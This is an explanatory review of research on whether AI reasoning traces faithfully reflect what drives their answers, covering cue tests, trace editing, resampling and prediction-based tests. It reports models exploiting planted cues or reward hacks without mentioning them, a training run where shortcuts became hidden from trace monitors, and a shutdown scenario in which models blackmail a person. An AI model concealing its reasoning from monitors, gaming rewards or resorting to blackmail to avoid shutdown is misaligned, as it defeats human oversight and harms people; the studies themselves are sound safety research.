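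DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of cues in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three possible reasons for the gap: the cues in the newer study were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. The claim "DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges 39% of cues" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the cues, the model version and the judge's criteria.

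People who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the cue mentioned than people who can read the trace. A keyword search, which Young calls approximate, found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of traces and about 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. Another possible explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short, so they may leave out most of the reasoning, including the cue. Checking whether the answers omit other important steps just as often would help to distinguish between these explanations.

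### Where and how the cue appears

Cue tests usually put the hint next to the question, but in ordinary work a model may find the same information in a retrieved file, an email or a pattern of past decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) puts a cue about which option someone prefers either in the user's message or in a tool result. It also compares a plain summary of the preference with raw material from which the model has to infer it. Both the cue's location and its form affected how faithful the traces were.

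Comparing the two places where the cue appears is cleaner than comparing a summary with raw material, because the wording of the cue stays the same. The only other difference is that the tool version's transcript includes a tool call, which the researchers wrote in advance. Comparing a summary with raw material changes the wording, the format and the amount of inference required at once.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tests a cue that no sentence in the prompt states. Its five-option questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test so hard that the models got only 7% to 31% right in the baseline condition. Several solved examples precede each question. In the baseline condition, the correct answers to these examples are in random positions. In the other condition, their positions follow a pattern that points the model towards or away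 from the right answer to the new question. The worked reasoning in the examples is identical in both conditions and never names an option by its letter, so the only systematic difference is the position of the correct answers, and the baseline serves as the control.

It is less clear what a faithful trace should contain in such a case. The model can repeat a professor's opinion, but a pattern of positions might raise the probability of an option without the network computing anything it could put into words. If so, the model fails to mention the pattern because it can't report it, and training it to be more candid might not help.

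Whether the cue points to the right answer may matter even more. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives it something to comment on, while a helpful one agrees with it. Researchers usually plant wrong answers because the effect is easy to see. The acknowledgement rates they report may therefore be much too high for influences that push a model towards an answer it already finds plausible.

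### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial, and a model might report ordinary influences more reliably. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument for each answer.

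A single contradictory pair may just be a mistake. If a model gets each question right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will contradict itself on 18% of pairs, half of them with two yeses and half with two noes. A large surplus of one kind, however, suggests that a bias towards yes or no affects the answers, and a trace that discusses only the sizes of X and Y doesn't mention this bias.

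This method shows that unfaithful reasoning also occurs with ordinary questions, but it can't produce an acknowledgement rate. The researchers didn't plant the influence, so they have to infer it from the pattern of answers. A trace might also omit that influence and still describe others correctly.

### Leaving something out or misreporting it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test treats an incomplete account as a false one. A network carries out many calculations in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text, so every trace must omit some of them. A trace may correctly describe several steps that led to the answer and still fail the test because it doesn't mention the professor's opinion. Another may pass because it mentions that opinion, even though the opinion had no effect on the answer.

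They first reproduced the usual result with three small Llama and Gemma models. When a model changed its answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the cue. They then applied other tests of faithfulness, including tests that edit the trace, and some traces that had failed the cue test passed. They also found that a trace can carry part of the cue's effect to the answer without mentioning the cue.

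To find out whether the models could mention the cue given more opportunity, they sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that moved to the cued answer. If c of those n mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 changed answers and 2 mentions, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 97%. Zaman and Srivastava average the result over questions. With the professor cue, Gemma reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With cues hidden in tags or in black squares that marked an option, the curves for all three models stayed nearly flat. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which they link to tight limits on the length of traces.

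The measure supports that conclusion only weakly. It rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the cue. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, faithful@16 would be about 90%, even though someone reading one trace would miss the influence 87% of the time. Extra attempts also don't make any single trace longer. Chen and colleagues found that traces that omitted the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, and Young found no consistent relation between length and acknowledgement across models. A shortage of space is therefore unlikely to be the general explanation.

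Zaman and Srivastava recognise that faithful@k might only pick out lucky runs. They reply that luck would produce similar growth for every cue, whereas the professor curve rose steeply and the others did not. But luck could also produce this pattern if the cues had different starting rates. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is 81% for a cue with a 10% chance per trace, but only 1.6% for a cue with a 0.1% chance. The flat curves do show that some cues are rarely mentioned, even across many traces.

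Their judge is another weak point, as Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge. Compared with human labels, only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel in the overall rate. If the judge flags 100 traces, 36 are real mentions, and since those are 31% of the total, the true number is about 116. But the argument depends on which traces don't mention the cue, and the judge can't identify those reliably. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the cue's words, and the findings held.

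The distinction is sound, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how a model solved a problem than to someone checking for one specific influence. A hospital that reads traces to find out whether a patient's gender affected a diagnosis will miss the effect if the traces omit it, whether the reasons they do give are accurate or made up.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the opposing position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that a trace alone does not explain an answer, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer, and that researchers need to verify the trace by other means. They accept that traces are useful for communicating with users. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Zaman and Srivastava write that they do not claim all traces are faithful, only that missing hint words do not prove a trace unfaithful. They also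 call the cue test a useful measure of reporting. So neither side would accept a trace as an explanation without further checks, and they disagree mainly about how much a failed cue test should lower confidence in the rest of the trace.

A trace can also be useful to a monitor without faithfully describing the whole computation. Young attributes this argument to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a trace that accurately reflects the model's reasoning from one that merely tends to contain signs of misbehaviour when misbehaviour occurs. The second kind is enough for monitoring, provided those signs still appear after further training.

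### How training changes disclosure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning trace too. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words in the traces became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

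Anyone who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour got worse. The two measures of disclosure also differ considerably. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, from 100 to 126, the silent ones would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those with some mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most shortcuts would then still have been mentioned in the trace, but with far fewer of the words being counted.

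Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the traces from view. This makes it more likely that the penalty on the traces, rather than training in general, caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

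Models can also rarely disclose what influenced their answers even when training does not penalise their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to encourage models to exploit cues. The models mentioned the exploit in less than 2% of cases. In their other experiments, rewarding correct answers made models modestly more likely to acknowledge cues at first, but the gains then levelled off.

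Training can also make models disclose these influences more often. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe verbalization fine-tuning, which teaches a model to state when a cue in the prompt influences its reasoning. Models with ordinary training exploited cues undetected most of the time, while models with the extra training still exploited cues but almost always said so. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the cues in the final test closely resembled those in training, so it is unclear whether the models would also disclose other kinds of influence.

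An acknowledgement rate therefore applies to one version of a model and may change after further training. Financial Express reports that newer models are also more able than earlier ones to shape their written reasoning on request.

### What silence and a mention show

If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a cue, this is stronger evidence that the cue had no effect when the model usually mentions cues that do affect its answers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a cue affected an answer, and the model mentions the cue in 5% of the cases where it had no effect. If the model mentions 25% of the cues that affect its answers, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the absence of a mention lowers the reader's estimate only to 44%. If the model mentioned 90% of them, the estimate would fall to about 10%. The reader needs a rate measured on a similar kind of influence, because a 90%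 rate for stolen answer keys doesn't show how often the model mentions a customer's accent or the order of a list.

A mention raises the estimate to 83% in the first case and 95% in the second. These figures depend heavily on the 5%, which the cue test doesn't measure.

 

In the first case, if the model also mentioned 25% of the cues that didn't change its answer, a mention would be no evidence that a cue had influenced the answer. Researchers could measure this rate by also reading the traces in which the cue left the answer unchanged.

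A model's written reasoning can mention cues more often without becoming more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to increase acknowledgement by altering a model's activations, but warns that this may only draw the model's attention to the planted cue. That could make its reasoning worse, because the cued answers are wrong. The study therefore also reports how often models use a cue and how often they use it without mentioning it. Even with the altered activations, unmentioned use ranged from about 19% to 77%, depending heavily on the cue.

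A model's written reasoning can also mention the wrong cause. Suppose the shop's assistant writes in its trace, "The instructions ask me to be brief, so I'll leave out the refund deadline." The request for brevity may not be the cause, because the control line, "It's Tuesday", raised omissions almost as much. The shop can use the trace to find a possible cause, then test it against the control line.

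## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

The shop's assistant may write in its reasoning that it is leaving out the refund deadline to be brief, but that sentence may have no effect on the reply. To find out, the shop could delete the sentence, let the model continue from there, and count how often the reply still omits the deadline. This tests whether the answer depends on the trace, which an acknowledgement rate can't do because it only measures how often the trace mentions a cue.

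The prompt can affect the answer by two routes, and both can operate in the same run. The model may write reasoning in response to the prompt and then take its answer from that reasoning. It also still has access to the prompt when it produces the answer, so information can pass directly from the prompt to the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat written reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes through it.

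### Sufficient, complete and necessary

Jia and colleagues break this down into three properties. With P for the prompt, C for the trace (the chain of thought) and A for the answer, they are:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
- Necessity: changing C changes A

H(A | C), the entropy of the answer given the trace, measures how uncertain a reader who sees only the trace would be about the answer. It is 1 bit if two answers are equally likely, and about 0.3 bits if one of the two has a 95% chance. A trace that ends with "so the answer is B" is sufficient to predict the answer, no matter how the model arrived at B.

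I(P; A | C) measures how much the prompt P helps a reader predict the answer A when they already have the trace C. If a professor's opinion in the prompt moves the answer to one option while the trace argues for another, the trace is incomplete, because the reader needs the prompt to predict the answer. Whether the trace was necessary for the answer is a causal question, so nobody can settle it just by reading transcripts. A trace may contain a flawless derivation of an answer that the model would have given without it.

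To measure necessity, Jia and colleagues hid the trace from the model while it produced the answer, and recorded how far the answer's probabilities shifted. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's only 54.3%, yet hiding the trace shifted Qwen's answers less. Jia and colleagues conclude that the size of this shift is unreliable as a measure on its own. However, acknowledging a hint is closer to completeness than to necessity, and by their own account a trace can have one property without the other. Other measures ranked the models as the researchers expected, but with only two models, a meaningless measure would have a 50% chance of producing the expected ranking.

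### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Lanham and colleagues ran the early experiments of this kind in 2023. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) reports that they cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text.

A researcher can cut a trace short after some sentence and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". If the model gives the same answer as it does after the full trace, it didn't need the rest. But this test can miss the importance of an early sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially reasons towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three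 digits. In the 13th sentence the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads it to the correct answer. Forcing an answer straight after that sentence makes it look useless, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

Researchers can insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning and test whether the later text follows it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace includes the step "511 + 30 = 541". They changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps of the trace. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it followed the edit about half the time.

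When the model follows a mistake in the trace, the trace clearly matters. When it doesn't, the result is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the trace and solved the original problem, which is still in the prompt, or it may have relied on another part of the trace, such as the correct 511 one step earlier. Kang and colleagues therefore also let the model continue writing after the edit and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the mistake in 44, carried it through to a wrong sum in 2, and returned to the right answer without mentioning the error in 14. Those 14 look like justifications of an answer the model already had. The 44 corrections could come from careful checking or from noticing a conflict with an answer already worked out.

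Sometimes a model follows its trace closely. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reversed the direction in the conclusion of a navigation model's trace, left the rest plausible, and found that performance collapsed. The paper takes this as proof that the model follows the reasoning and doesn't just copy words like "turn right", but a model that only copied the direction from the conclusion would have failed in the same way.

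Paraphrasing a reasoning trace changes its wording but keeps its meaning. If the answer stays the same, the exact words didn't matter, but the meaning may not have mattered either, since a model whose answer doesn't depend on the trace would also give the same answer. Paraphrases are more useful as a control when testing whether inserted mistakes change the answer.

### Removing one step at a time

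Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed single sentences from the step-by-step answers of 16 models. They then showed each model the question again with the remaining sentences and recorded whether its answer changed. On 486 medical exam questions, removing one step changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6-R only 1.7% of the time. The results for two other tasks varied enormously between models:

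| Model | Judging whether a review is positive | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning. But a low score doesn't show that a model ignores the steps. Suppose a model relies only on its trace when a customer asks for a refund, and the trace gives two reasons to refuse: the purchase was 40 days ago, past the 30-day limit, and the item was a final sale.

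| Reasons left in the trace | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both | Refuse |
| Only the date | Refuse |
| Only the final sale | Refuse |
| Neither | Refund |

If a trace gives two reasons for a refusal and either is enough, removing one at a time never changes the answer. The score is then 0%, even though the refusal depends entirely on the trace. Detecting that dependence requires removing both reasons together. The medical answers averaged about six steps, and six steps give 64 combinations to test. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, which is far too many to test every combination.

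Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection. They argue that if a trace contains k separate routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so the score can't exceed 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for judging a review. But 1/k is only the maximum score, so a score of 0.1% implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough for a score of zero in the refund example.

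They also showed the models one step at a time. In the medical test, a single step was enough for Claude to give its original answer 88.9% of the time. Redundant steps would produce this result, but Claude may instead have answered the question afresh, since it was still in the prompt. Comparing accuracy with and without the steps helps to separate these explanations. On school mathematics, step-by-step working raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 points, yet removing one step changed only 3.6% of its answers. The working as a whole evidently helped, even though the model rarely needed any one step. One reason may be that later steps repeat earlier results. If a trace contains "5 + 3 = 8" and then "8 × 2 = 16", deleting the first step leaves the 8 in the second.

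The high scores need as much caution as the low ones. When o4-mini saw a review with a single step, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, although tossing a coin would match it about half the time. Perhaps the scoring program often failed to find an answer and counted the failure as a change. A similar fault had already inflated Claude's score for classifying news articles, which fell from 73% to 3.5% after a correction to the program. The doubt about o4-mini's score weakens the study's claim that reinforcement learning makes models depend on their steps, since o4-mini is one of its main examples.

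A step's effect on the answer also depends on its position. Basu and Chakraborty describe other work from 2026 that corrupted individual steps and measured how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. The effect disappeared about 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. By then a model has often settled on an answer and is restating or checking it. An average over all steps therefore combines earlier steps that may affect the answer with later ones that mostly don't.

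### Resampling from a chosen step

Deleting a sentence from a finished trace leaves in place everything the model wrote because of it. Resampling discards that text too. The researcher keeps the trace up to a sentence S, has the model continue from there 100 times, and compares the final answers with those from 100 continuations that include S. Many of the new continuations begin with a sentence T that means much the same as S, so Bogdan and colleagues count only those in which T has a different meaning:

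importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If two answers are equally likely without S and split 80–20 with it, the importance is about 0.22.

Bogdan and colleagues used 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on ten mathematics problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. Forcing an immediate answer had given the opposite ranking. Both results make sense, because a plan determines which calculation comes next and the calculation supplies the number. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) uses a related measure, the chance that the model succeeds when it continues from a partial trace. In the binary example, this chance fell between the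 6th and 12th sentences and rose sharply at the 13th.

Resampling doesn't fully solve redundancy, because the model may write the removed idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. They applied this to the blackmail scenario, in which a model faces shutdown by someone who is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail.

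Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed the outcome. The divergence was 0.001 to 0.003, roughly equivalent to moving a 50% blackmail rate by 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. This is evidence against the written survival motive having caused the models to blackmail people. Macar and colleagues present the finding as a null result, since a motive could operate inside the network without appearing in the text.

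They also used resampling to follow the effect of a hint that the trace never mentions. For 40 exam questions, they chose a trace in which the model had adopted a professor's wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and generated 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint had evidently influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. The answer can therefore depend on a trace that leaves out the most important influence on it.

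### Text the model would not have written

Another weakness of inserting mistakes is that the model probably wouldn't have written the edited trace, and the edit itself may change how the model uses it. Kang and colleagues tested this through attention, the mechanism by which a network draws information from earlier tokens. They recorded the model's attention patterns while it solved 20 other addition problems with unedited traces, then imposed those patterns while it read the edited traces.

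| Attention while reading the edited step | Follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |

The control in the last row shows that imposing a pattern is not enough to make the model follow the edit. The model probably uses this step normally, but its attention shifts away from the number when the number is wrong. If so, the ordinary test would greatly understate how much the model relies on the step. These figures come from the second addition in the trace, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. The task is also easy enough that the model may not need its trace.

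Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other reasoning traces had almost no effect. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, blackmail fell by as much as 100%. Part of the difference may come from what the sentences say, because a sentence the model writes in context can be more specific than a stock one.

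Models are much worse at reporting such edits. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) altered the first half of some traces, let the models continue, and asked whether they suspected a change. Their accuracy was typically not significantly better than chance. This is evidence that models don't generally recognise tampering, but it doesn't contradict the attention experiment, because a network may give less weight to a wrong number without being able to report that it was changed.

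### Testing only correct answers

Researchers often edit only reasoning traces that led to a correct answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, replaced traces with an ellipsis or inserted a mistake, using 50 correct responses for each model and dataset. This makes a changed answer easy to interpret, but the sample overrepresents easy questions, and a model may use its reasoning differently on those.

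Pan and Pan measured the effect of this selection with arithmetic problems made of linked operations. They changed one intermediate value in each problem and checked whether the model gave the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 did so on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of the 515 whose original version it had solved. If F is 1 when the model follows the edit and R is 1 when its original answer was right, the gap is

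gap = Cov(F, R) / P(R = 1)

GLM-5.3 both solved the original and followed the edit on 299 problems, so the gap is (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515, or 7.4 percentage points. The gap would be zero if following the edit had nothing to do with solving the original. The three other models that made mistakes had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, and only the largest of these was statistically significant. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, because problems with fewer operations were generally easier both to solve and to solve again after the edit.

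The formula holds for any yes-or-no score, but this one provides little evidence about reasoning traces because Pan and Pan edited the problem, not the model's trace, and the model solved each version from scratch. GLM-5.3 got 51.5% of the original problems right and 50.7% of the edited ones, so the score for "following the edit" may measure little more than ordinary accuracy.

A placebo condition could have helped to check this. Pan and Pan define one, an edit that preserves the problem's meaning and therefore its answer, but they use it to validate the problem set and report no placebo rate for any model. Without that rate, nobody can tell how often the models failed because the value changed and how often any edit would have made them fail.

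The bias can also go the other way. If a model can answer easy questions without its trace, a test restricted to correct answers will make the trace look less necessary than it is on hard questions. Reporting results for all answers as well as for the correct ones would show the size and direction of the difference.

### Which tasks need the trace

A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of consecutive operations before it produces a token. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that tasks that take more steps as the input grows therefore require written intermediate results. Writing down a result lets the model use it in its next pass through the network. The model can recall a fact or match a familiar pattern without writing down intermediate results.

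The answer is therefore likely to depend on the written reasoning in a long calculation, a search with dead ends, or a plan in which each step builds on the one before. This is much less likely when the model names a capital city, classifies the sentiment of an obviously angry review or adds two small numbers. Medical questions can be of either kind. Recognising a well-known syndrome from its classic signs may be recall, while working out a dose from several measurements takes a chain of steps.

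Experiments with controlled tasks partly support this. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 short reviews with one clear cue and 100 with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Removing a reasoning step changed 3% of Claude Opus's answers in the first set and 35% in the second. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 8% and 28%. But on arithmetic problems with three or four consecutive operations, removing a step changed only 7% of Claude's answers. These problems may be too short to require written reasoning, and the model could also redo the calculation from the question.

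Deciding whether to mention a refund deadline doesn't take a long calculation either. The shop's assistant could leave the deadline out whatever reasoning is in its trace, so the shop will learn more from counting omissions than from reading the reasons given for them. Traces are more useful for catching misbehaviour that requires a model to work through many steps.

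## Can an explanation be tested by what it predicts?

Suppose an engineer at the shop thinks the request to be brief caused the missing refund warnings. The engineer would then expect most of the warnings to return when "It's Tuesday" replaces "be brief", but omissions fell only from 31 to 29. A colleague who thought any extra line would cause omissions would have predicted the result much better.

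Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability: an explanation is good to the extent that it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. To measure it, they show a predictor, who may be a person or another model, the original input, the model's answer and a changed input. The predictor guesses the model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it:

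gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The comparison is necessary because many changes don't affect the answer, so a predictor who always guesses that it will stay the same can be right most of the time without understanding the model.

Testing an explanation by what it predicts doesn't require knowing the true cause of an answer, which is usually unknown. It is also a lower standard, because an explanation can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the computation inside the network. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an explanation only as a claim about behaviour that experiments can check.

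### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE that, unlike a cue test, looks for causes nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour and stays fixed from then on.
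3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and compares the behaviour rates. It does this roughly 10 to 15 times per behaviour.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, its first argument, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates, 70% to 95% and 1% to 17%, are far apart. Other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

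| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

All three renamings replace the same two names, so the size of the edit can't explain why their error rates differ. The error becomes more common the more strongly the names suggest the two ends of a range.

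The investigator's written conclusions are less reliable than its measurements. For example, asking for bugs in the prompt halved Gemma's error rate, but the investigator still rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug, because the error persisted in 43% of responses. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they base their tests only on the measured effects of edits.

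Some behaviours need two causes at once. In an example from *Sample binary causal claims*, a page of CHIVE results, a user asked Gemma to correct a message about smoke detectors "sent last month for configuration". In 16 of 30 responses, Gemma changed "the mentioned spare devices" to "the configured spare devices", which added a claim the user hadn't made. Changing "for configuration" to "for testing" reduced this to 0 of 30. Changing "mentioned" to "these" also eliminated it, even with "configuration" still in the message. An explanation that named only one of the two words would have predicted one of these results but not the other.

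CHIVE can also check the reasons in a reasoning trace. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, in all 30 responses, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about the rate expected from random choice (2 in 14). Popularity might still matter a little if being last counts against a show, but it can't explain why the model chose the show every time when it was first.

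### Could tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15, and they discarded the cases in between. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of a difference can reach 13 points, so discarding the middle cases prevents many labelling errors, but not all. If an edit's true effect were to cut a rate from 65% to 35%, the measured change would be 15 points or less about one time in nine, and the claim would be wrongly labelled false.

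A predictor model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it was given only the transcript. In the others it could also use one of three tools that read the studied model's activations: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features. The scores below are the chance that the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

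| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini's predictions worse. Neither allowing more tool calls nor switching the model under study from Gemma to Qwen3-8B made a difference.

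To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues examined the outputs of the natural-language autoencoder. The outputs often mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change. But they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 claims (0.6%) whose edit changed the behaviour. The predictor had to infer the connection, and was sometimes wrong. In one case, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor predicted that changing the default would have no effect, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

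The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and investigators try to find it. The quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can already read it.

The tools may add little even when they are used only to suggest explanations, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked each for its five best guesses. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test covered only four cases, however, and didn't examine other uses, such as scanning thousands of transcripts for something odd.

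Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The predictor could read the activations but not alter them, because altering them comes close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the best achievable score is unknown. The sample of claims is also skewed towards behaviours with clean causes, since filters for concrete mechanisms, repeatable effects and single changes reduced the 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294. The tools gave no advantage on the full set either. Most importantly, anyone who can run the model can try the edit instead of predicting its result. The tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested shaped a decision, and the study is only indirect evidence about those.

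### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict, from their own transcripts, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They then tested the models on cues, which were not part of the training. In half the cases, removing the cue would change the answer.

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted almost every time that removing the cue would change its answer, so its predictions were useless. After training, when the cue was a user's own verdict on a moral dispute, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the cue mattered and 9% of the cases where it didn't. With exam questions the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still predicted many changes that didn't happen. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B rarely made that mistake, but even after training it predicted only 11% of the changes in the moral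 disputes and 45% in the exam questions. On new CHIVE claims, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

Testing on a different kind of problem matters because success with planted cues may not carry over. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts trained models to mention a cue in their reasoning only when it had affected the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points in cue tests but only 2 in a more general setting with benchmark questions.

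A model that learns to predict its own behaviour might be using privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks, or it might just be learning from the training examples, as another model could. To test which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with Llama's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

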